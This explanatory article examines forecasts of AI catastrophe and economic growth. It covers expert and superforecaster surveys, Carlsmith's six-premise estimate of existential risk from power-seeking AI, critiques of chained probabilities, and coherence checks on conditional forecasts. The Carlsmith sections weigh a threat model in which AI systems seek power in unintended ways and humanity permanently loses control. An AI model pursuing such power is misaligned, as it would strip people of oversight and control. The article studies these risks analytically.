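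The panel was too cautious about coding, one of the skills that AI research needs most. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. A reader of the results thought this overstated the advance, because the set had only 15 problems and earlier models had between them already solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total by two. Still, forecasters who expected this level of performance to take five years may also have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of AI research at Anthropic at about twice its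 historical level.

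## How likely do forecasters think catastrophe is if advanced AI arrives?

If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the median AI expert sees a 10% chance that it will cause a global catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2% if progress is slow. The LEAP panel gave these answers in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. An event counted as a catastrophe if AI directly caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

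| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could become catastrophic. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

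The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size, from any cause, by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated what share of the total risk each person attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Without assuming any scenario, the same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, though $100 billion of damage could count as catastrophic there too. They also assumed that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, rather than that AI reaches a given capability. Other forecasts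 cover a single danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% given certain AI capabilities.

None of these numbers includes the steps by which a forecaster thinks capable AI could cause mass death. METR's pilot has a similar limitation, since its two groups assumed the same acceleration and still disagreed widely about extreme events. Researchers had earlier tried to lay out the steps.

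### Carlsmith's chain

A forecaster can list the things that would all have to happen before a catastrophe, and judge each one on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened. She then multiplies:

P(all of them) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

The extinction tree worked in the other direction, starting from an overall estimate and looking for events that would change it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a chain of six premises to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, but need not involve extinction. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they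 could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
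| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave premise 3 only a 40% probability because testing might reveal many problems before release, and companies would have good reasons not to release a system they distrusted. But if premises 2 and 3 are both true, people are probably building dangerous systems that they are tempted to use. He therefore thought a failure causing $1 trillion of damage was more likely than not. He was less sure that the failure would spread to all of humanity, because $1 trillion is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

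Doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the estimated risk. Raising either premise 3 or premise 5 from 40% to 80% would bring the risk to 10.3%. Premises with lower probabilities have more room to rise, so they can increase the risk more. Being certain of either premise 3 or premise 5 would raise it to 12.8%, while being certain of premise 6 would raise it only to 5.4%.

Small changes to the probabilities of several premises have a large combined effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the overall estimate to 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

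### What superforecasters made of the same premises

Open Philanthropy then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. In September 2022, 21 of them, including ten with expertise in AI, each judged the premises independently. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could challenge one another. They made their final forecasts in May 2023.

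| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | After discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

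The superforecasters' columns show medians. After discussion, these superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that dangerous systems would be possible, attractive to build and hard to make safe. Their medians for these first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the later premises. If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5%. Premise 5 matters most. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with their 5% on that premise alone would cut his overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.6%.

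Another dozen people reviewed the report separately, and they also disagreed mainly about what would follow from capable AI. Two of them gave premise 1 almost the same probability, 75% and 77%, but put the overall risk at 0.00002% and 65%.

The answers to premise 6 are harder to interpret. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a number in the first round, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. A split this wide suggests that they read the premise in different ways, though some may have thought that life under AI rule could turn out well. The median of 40% may therefore not reflect anyone's considered view.

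Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He had so far found their written arguments unpersuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust their forecasts on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks this style of reasoning is misleading and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Each success was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate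 than Silver had thought, and Silver hadn't allowed for that in his probabilities for the later stages.

The same mistake could make AI look too safe. Suppose that three things must go wrong before a catastrophe, and that a forecaster gives each a 50% chance. If she simply multiplies, she gets 12.5%. But she may have said 50% only because she doesn't know whether AI is hard or easy to control. Suppose each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, and she thinks the two cases equally likely. The chance that all three go wrong is then

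0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If the first thing goes wrong, control is probably hard, so she should put the chance of the second going wrong at 82%. If the second also goes wrong, she should put the chance of the third going wrong at 89%. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

Carlsmith accepts that the danger is real, and he gave premise 4 a higher probability because it followed premises 2 and 3. His numbers don't show whether this adjustment was large enough.

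Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If someone splits an event with a 90% chance into 24 premises, they must give each one about 99.6% for the product to be 90%. If they give each one 95%, which sounds confident, the product is only 29%, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding premises.

A pessimist can also raise the estimate by dividing survival into steps. Two of the report's reviewers thought Carlsmith should have asked what must go right for humanity to survive. If six safeguards must all work, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones did, the chance that at least one fails is 74%. So the bias depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps.

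To check his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He doesn't think this rules out much bias, because he was already used to the six-premise version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also points out that an argument with fewer premises can leave necessary steps unstated, and that a direct guess at the conclusion leaves all of them unstated.

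The superforecasters' overall answers aren't much of a check either. In the first round, most gave a figure close to the product of the probabilities they had assigned to the premises, which suggests that they simply multiplied them. A better test would be to give the six premises to one random group, the three premises to another and only the conclusion to a third. If a chain of premises lowers people's estimates, the first group should give the lowest risk.

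Yudkowsky's post also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether doctors could one day revive frozen people. Kaufman replied that he had judged each step assuming the earlier ones had gone well, and that he wanted more evidence before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions down this way all the time. Their success suggests that the method can work on short-range questions. It is weaker evidence for a chain of estimates that ends in 2070, because forecasters get no feedback showing when they have adjusted too little.

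A chain can also miss other routes to the same outcome. Someone might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or a system less capable than premise 1 describes might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. His estimate excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power. One reviewer put the risk at 30% from power-seeking AI and 35–40% from all AI-related existential catastrophes.

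One superforecaster's answers show how much these other routes could matter. The probabilities this person gave for the six premises multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate of the risk was 15%. Either most of the risk lay outside that chain, or the forecaster didn't believe their own probabilities for the premises.

### Risk by 2070 and risk given AI by 2070

Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. If catastrophe can't happen without them,

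P(catastrophe by 2070) = P(systems by 2070) × P(catastrophe by 2070 | systems by 2070)

Dividing 5.1% by 0.65 gives 7.9%, his estimate of the risk if the systems are possible by then. As with Ruth's and Karl's growth forecasts, a 10% chance that the systems arrive and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do would also give an overall risk of 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's main questions about AI and extinction were unconditional, but in a later survey participants made forecasts on the assumption that AGI, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. In a second version, they assumed that world output had risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The table shows the medians for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts.

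| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given the jump in output by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given the jump in output by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

When asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters gave estimates more than four times as high as their unconditional ones, and experts gave estimates three times as high. Part of the increase may come from the wording, because the conditional questions didn't require AI to be the cause. The experts were less worried when the condition was a jump in output, perhaps because such fast growth suggests that people are still running the economy successfully.

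These figures are four years old, and there are other reasons for caution. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and this may have drawn the experts towards that number. Some participants recalled careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

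People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat these forecasts. "Experts see a 6% risk of extinction", without the condition, overstates the experts' unconditional forecast by a factor of three. People can also leave out the date, which matters because the tournament's superforecasters put the risk by 2200 at three times the risk by 2100 under the same condition.

In Good Judgment's project, superforecasters put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070. The two forecasts are consistent because the 6% assumes that AGI arrives and allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Someone who gave both the 40% and the 6% would put the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to such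 a catastrophe by 2200 at 2.4%.

For people who are almost sure that advanced AI is coming, conditional and unconditional forecasts are nearly the same. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. They were a group selected for concern about such risks, and none of them gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. Assuming AGI by 2070 would therefore change most of their answers very little. Other forecasters' unconditional estimates should rise as advanced AI gets closer, even if they think it is no more dangerous than before.

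## Do people's conditional and unconditional answers fit together?

A person's forecasts are coherent if their overall forecast is consistent, under the rules of probability, with their forecast for each scenario and the probability they give each scenario. In the 2026 survey, the economists' growth forecasts are almost exactly coherent when combined, but many individuals' forecasts are not. About a third of the members of the public gave growth forecasts that contradicted one another.

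### What has to agree

The law of total probability holds exactly for averages, but not for medians. Karl's average forecast of 3% combines a 10% chance of 12% growth with a 90% chance of 2%. If he is certain of both growth figures, his overall median is 2%. A survey that collects medians would record that 2%, which doesn't match the 3% weighted average of his scenario forecasts, so he would look inconsistent even though he had made no mistake.

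A weaker rule does hold for medians, which is that the overall median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. Suppose a forecaster's median growth forecasts are 2.0% for slow AI progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. In every scenario, growth has at least a 50% chance of being 2.0% or more, so it has at least that chance overall, and her overall median can't be below 2.0%. By the same argument, it can't be above 3.3%. The same rule holds for any other percentile.

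If a forecaster gives whole distributions, the conditional and unconditional answers have to fit together at every threshold. For example, the overall chance of growth above 5% must equal the average of the chances in the separate scenarios, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Forecasts can pass the tests for averages and medians and still fail this one.

An incoherent forecaster can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Molly's expert put an event at 10%, but his conditional forecasts implied 13%. He should be willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. He should also be willing to pay 9 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event and a related development both happen (0.2 × 0.45), and 4 cents for one that pays $1 if the event happens without the development (0.8 × 0.05). Anyone who makes all three trades with him receives 13 cents,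 pays 10 cents, and keeps the 3-cent difference, because the ticket payouts cancel whether or not the event happens.

Coherence prevents such losses, but *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) points out that a coherent forecast can still be wrong. One person can be sure that AI will double growth and another that it will have no effect on growth, and both can be coherent.

### Checking the economists' figures

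Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–30 under slow, moderate and rapid progress by their average scenario probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

Their unconditional median was 2.5%. The same calculation works well for some of the survey's other questions and less well for others:

| Economists' medians | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated unconditionally |
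|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–30 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, 2050 | 25% | 44.7% | 62% | 39.5% | 40% |
| Working hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5.6% | 5% |

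Every unconditional figure lies within the range of the scenario figures. The gaps in the last three rows don't prove that anyone was incoherent. A small chance of very heavy AI use raises an average more than a median, as in Karl's case, and many people probably rounded unemployment to a whole number. The calculation also combines average probabilities with median forecasts, which don't have to fit together exactly.

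A good match doesn't prove that individuals are coherent either. Three economists could all give the scenario probabilities and growth forecasts in the first row, but make unconditional forecasts of 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Their median would match the 2.5% implied by their conditional answers, even though two of the three had contradicted themselves.

Average forecasts can also look incoherent when each forecaster is coherent. Ruth and Karl each give coherent answers, and both expect growth of 3%. Their average probability for the milestone is 45%, and their average forecasts are 7.6% growth with it and 2% without it. Those averages imply growth of 4.5%, which neither of them expects. The mismatch arises because the person who expects the larger effect also thinks the milestone is less likely, and averaging each answer separately hides this. Checking whether a person is coherent therefore requires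 that person's own answers.

### The survey's seven flags

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's median forecasts:

| Flag | What triggered it | Must a coherent forecaster pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The unconditional forecast is far from the weighted average of the scenario forecasts | Only if medians equal averages |
| 2 | The unconditional forecast is outside the range of the scenario forecasts | Yes |
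| 3 | The moderate forecast isn't between the slow and rapid ones | No |
| 4 | Faster AI progress has the opposite effect to the one that more than 85% of people expect | No |
| 5 | Faster AI progress has opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 | No |
| 6 | The number looks implausible, such as growth below −2% or above 30% | No |
| 7 | The unemployed and three groups of workers add up to more than 100% of the labour force | Only if medians equal averages |

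The published tolerance for Flag 1 is strangely loose. An answer is flagged only if the gap between the unconditional forecast and the value implied by the person's other answers is more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who forecast growth of 2.5% would pass unless their other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. For someone who forecast 61% labour force participation, the gap would have to exceed 305 percentage points, which is impossible. The 5 may be a misprint for 0.5 or 0.05.

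Flag 2 doesn't use the scenario probabilities. A forecaster could give rapid progress a 1% chance, forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios, and still pass Flag 2 with an unconditional forecast of 3.3%. Only Flag 1 could catch that mistake, but its published tolerance is too loose to do so.

The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers were flagged, but didn't contact the public. They explained the check, listed those answers and invited people to correct any mistakes. They also said that nobody had to change an answer that reflected their real view, and offered $50 to those who spent a long time on the review.

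Flag 2 was the only ground for exclusion. If someone failed it for an outcome in a given year and didn't revise their answer, the researchers dropped all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year. In the main charts, one failure in either year was enough to remove a person from the chart for that outcome:

| | Left out for growth | Left out for participation |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5 of 69 | 9 of 69 |
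| AI experts | 5 of 52 | 5 of 52 |
| Superforecasters | 3 of 38 | 4 of 38 |
| Public | 140 of 401 | 175 of 401 |

The public's failure rate looks much worse partly because only the other groups had a second chance. Even so, 35% is high for a test that a person could pass by giving any one of their three scenario forecasts as their unconditional forecast.

The revisions and exclusions changed the results only slightly. The economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2025–30 and stayed at 3.5% for 2045–50. The growth medians changed most for the superforecasters and the public, whose forecasts for 2045–50 under rapid progress each fell by half a point, to 4.0% and 4.5% respectively. Forecasts of participation in 2050 under rapid progress moved by about a point or less in every group.

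### A stricter test

Where people gave 10th and 90th percentiles as well as medians, researchers can test whether a forecaster's overall uncertainty is wide enough to include what she expects from rapid progress. Consider these growth forecasts:

| | Probability | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | not asked | 1% | not asked |
| Moderate | 30% | not asked | 2% | not asked |
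| Rapid | 30% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Unconditional | | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The forecaster's answers conflict, even though the weighted average of her conditional medians equals her unconditional median (0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.5%). She gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and a 50% chance that growth would then exceed 5%. This implies at least a 15% chance of growth above 5%, but in her unconditional forecast she gives only a 10% chance of growth above 3.5%.

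Karger and colleagues looked for such contradictions using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They fitted a curve to each person's percentiles, treated slow and moderate progress as one combined scenario, and worked out what its variance would have to be. If rapid progress has probability p, the overall variance is

σ² = pσ_R² + (1 − p)σ_SM² + p(μ_R − μ)² + (1 − p)(μ_SM − μ)²

Here μ is the overall mean. R marks the mean and variance for rapid progress, and SM marks those for the combined scenario. The first two terms are the uncertainty within each scenario, and the last two come from the distance between the scenarios.

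If normal (bell-shaped) curves fit the forecaster's answers, her overall variance is 0.61. But the uncertainty within the rapid scenario contributes 0.73 and the distance between the scenarios contributes 2.68, which already add up to 3.41. For the total to be 0.61, the variance for slow and moderate progress would have to be −4.0. Variance can't be negative, so no set of beliefs is consistent with both her answers and these curves.

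The researchers applied the test to five outcomes in both 2030 and 2050. Their appendix gives these failure rates, to which the last column adds a simple average:

| | Growth 2025–30 | Growth 2045–50 | Range over all ten questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% | 16% | 6–16% | 11% |
| AI experts | 22% | 13% | 10–30% | 19% |
| Superforecasters | 17% | 9% | 0–17% | 10% |
| Public | 38% | 41% | 22–42% | 31% |

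The paper's main text instead gives a range of 11% to 21% for economists and doesn't explain the difference. It also describes superforecasters as failing less often than economists, but the two groups' averages from the appendix are almost the same. With at most 38 superforecasters, one person changes their failure rate by nearly three percentage points, so small differences between the groups mean little.

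A forecaster may also fail the test because of the curve the researchers fitted, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Karl expects growth of about 12% with the milestone and about 2% without it, with a standard deviation of one point in both cases. His correct unconditional 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are then 0.8%, 2.1% and 7.2%. The researchers fitted a normal curve to growth forecasts, but a normal curve doesn't fit a forecast this lopsided. One with the same distance between its 10th and 90th percentiles has a variance of about 6, while the distance between Karl's two scenarios requires a variance of more than 8, so he would fail the test even though his forecasts are coherent.

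People like Karl, who think rapid progress is unlikely but would have enormous effects, are especially likely to fail this way. When the researchers analyzed why forecasters disagree, they left out everyone who failed.

### Confusion or noise?

People also give incoherent probabilities on subjects other than AI. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) calls human probability judgments "famously incoherent" and gives the example of the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People who commit it think two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Someone might give a higher chance to "AI destroys millions of jobs and Congress introduces a basic income" than to "Congress introduces a basic income", because the longer version supplies a reason for Congress to act. A conditional question could similarly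 suggest a route to the outcome that the forecaster hadn't considered when answering the unconditional one.

Another explanation, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater put forward in 2020, is that people estimate probabilities from small mental samples. Suppose a forecaster imagines ten futures for each question and counts how many contain the event. If the event occurs in 20% of the futures she might imagine, she has about a 30% chance of counting exactly two and an 11% chance of counting none. So her answers to related questions will often clash even though her underlying beliefs are consistent.

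Asking people the same questions again would help to tell these explanations apart. Noise would vary between attempts, and averaging several answers would reduce it, but a real contradiction would persist. Karger and colleagues invited people to review their answers, which isn't the same as having them answer again from scratch.

Potash made this distinction for seven AI models. In one problem, three news sources of unknown quality report on whether a textile plant will close. A model has to estimate the chance that it will close, the chance that one of the sources is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

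0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The models answered each question separately, so they couldn't adjust one answer to match another. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed by less than two percentage points on average from those implied by their other estimates. The least coherent, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

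Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's was mostly noise that changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted across wordings. The persistent gaps also varied from problem to problem, so adding a fixed correction to every answer wouldn't remove them. Models that reasoned longer weren't more coherent.

### Should coherent forecasters count for more?

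If coherent forecasters are more accurate, researchers could give their answers more weight, a method called coherence weighting. Excluding people who fail a coherence check is a crude version of this, since it gives their answers a weight of zero.

Comparing a person's conditional and unconditional answers can reveal errors. If their stated forecast differs from the one their other answers imply, at least one of the two must be wrong by at least half the gap. For example, if the stated forecast is 2% and the implied one is 8%, at least one is three or more points from the right answer. A small gap doesn't show that the answers are accurate, because someone who enters 2.5% in every box is perfectly coherent.

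Potash's results support the argument. Within every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was large, the direct answers were two to five times as far from the truth as when it was small. But these were artificial problems with exact solutions, and forecasters of AI's effects have nothing comparable to check their answers against.

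Real forecasting questions give a less tidy picture. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI models from 2024 on events that had since been decided. They measured incoherence by the profit that a trader could be certain of making against a model's forecasts, and compared it with the model's Brier score. Three of their ten checks involved conditional forecasts:

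| What must agree | Correlation with error, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation with error, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A), and P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A), and its weighted average with and without B | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Models that did well on the first two checks were usually more accurate. The researchers learned almost nothing about accuracy from the third check, which corresponds to comparing conditional and unconditional forecasts in the economic survey. A second measure of incoherence gave 0.77 and 0.06 for that check, so even the result for questions from forecasting sites depends on the method. Stronger models also tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which may partly explain the high correlations.

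This is weak support for weighting economists' answers by coherence. The survey could provide better evidence once growth for 2025–30 is known. The researchers can then check whether people who passed the coherence tests predicted growth better than those who failed, and whether revised forecasts did better than the originals.

### Does fixing the numbers fix the beliefs?

When forecasts contradict one another, there is usually more than one way to reconcile them. Molly's expert could make his four numbers fit by changing any one of them:

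| What he changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 10% | 13% |
| Chance of the related development | 20% | 12.5% |
| Chance of the event with the development | 45% | 30% |
| Chance of the event without it | 5% | 1.25% |

All four corrections are equally coherent, but they reflect different beliefs. The first leaves the development's importance unchanged, while the third greatly reduces it. Only the expert can say which number he no longer believes, and he may have to think about the subject again to find out.

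Automatically correcting inconsistent forecasts doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts on related questions until they agreed. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Potash found that replacing a model's direct answer with the one implied by its other estimates brought it closer to the truth in less than half of cases. When the two answers were far apart, the implied one was closer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. A survey that always used the answers implied by conditional forecasts would therefore make some forecasters' results more accurate and others' less accurate.

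Researchers could avoid contradictions by calculating one answer from the others, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their study of extinction risk. This shortens the survey, but it also removes contradictions that might show that someone misread a question or hadn't thought it through.

Karger and colleagues invited forecasters to revise their answers but left the choice to them. Forecasters may then make only the smallest change that will satisfy the researchers. Flags 3, 4 and 6 add another risk because they mark unusual opinions as well as contradictions. Forecasters who learn that more than 85% of the others disagree with them may give in, even if the email says they don't have to.

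Some forecasters have thought carefully about their unusual opinions. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part describes giving a median forecast of 32% annual growth for 2030–50 in the Forecasting Research Institute's parallel LEAP survey. A forecast that high would have triggered Flag 6 as a possible typing error. The superforecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress was moderate or rapid, and thought the difference in speed would change the date by only a couple of years. The superforecaster concedes that this was probably a poor match for what the researchers meant by the scenarios.

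None of the seven flags could detect that mismatch. The superforecaster also suspects that other participants imagined rapid progress until 2030 followed by a halt. Someone who imagined this could also give coherent answers, but their forecast for rapid progress would describe a very different future from the superforecaster's. To learn which future each had in mind, researchers would have to ask both what they expect AI to be able to do in 2040.

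## Does conditioning separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about consequences?

Two forecasters who imagine different futures under the same scenario can seem to disagree about economics when they actually disagree about AI. This is a problem for the main claim made for conditional forecasts, that they separate disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive from disagreement about what will follow. The best test of this claim is a dispute about economic growth, in which Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion from Karger and colleagues.

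### The dispute about growth

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's view that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and less about its current effect on the economy, how fast it will spread, or how well its work can replace human work.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compares 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Many of the low estimates assume AI of limited ability. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects only 4.6% of tasks. Goldman Sachs leaves out robots and outdoor work. Anton Korinek and a co-author get growth of 18% by assuming that AI can do every task within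 20 years. They use the same framework for a business-as-usual scenario, in which there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. Cunningham's view fits well here, because the two scenarios differ in what AI can do but share the same economics.

Other entries fit it less well. Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and expects this to add about 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, growth ranges from 12% to more than 20% when AI has automated 30–40% of useful tasks. AI does a similar amount of work in both cases, so most of the gap in growth must come from the economic assumptions. GATE, for example, allows for enormous investment in computing.

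A model's output may also differ from what its makers believe, so comparing published models doesn't show how far people disagree. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he didn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He thought such growth would take longer to arrive, and he wasn't sure the model was right.

Some assumptions concern both AI's capabilities and the economy. Acemoglu's 23% depends on how cheap AI becomes, which is partly a matter of capability, and on whether firms can use it profitably, which is partly a matter of economics. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread of forecasts to three disagreements: which tasks AI can automate, how much institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation. The third also combines a question about AI, whether it can design and interpret experiments,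 with a question about growth, whether good ideas become harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply.

### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues' survey allows a more direct test, because the same people gave scenario probabilities and growth forecasts. The researchers pooled everyone's forecasts, measured the variance, and divided it by source.

To see how the pool works, imagine drawing a growth rate from it. First draw a scenario, using the group's average probabilities. Next draw a forecaster, giving more weight to people who thought that scenario likely. Finally, draw a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario. If Y is growth, S is the scenario and F is the forecaster, the variance of the result is

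Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(E[Y | S] | F)] + Var(E[E[Y | S] | F])

The first term is each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and the second is disagreement between forecasters about that growth. The third is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the fourth is disagreement between forecasters about how likely the scenarios are.

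The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, and treat slow and moderate progress as one scenario:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Both have a standard deviation of 0.9 points for growth after rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

On average, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. A thinks it four times as likely as B does, so A gets 80% of the weight in the rapid scenario, and the pooled growth forecast there is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. In the other scenario A gets 40% of the weight, and the pooled forecast is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 2.4% = 2.24%. The gap between the two pooled forecasts is 5.36 percentage points.

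| Source of variance | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 5.36² × 0.165 = 4.74 | 78% |
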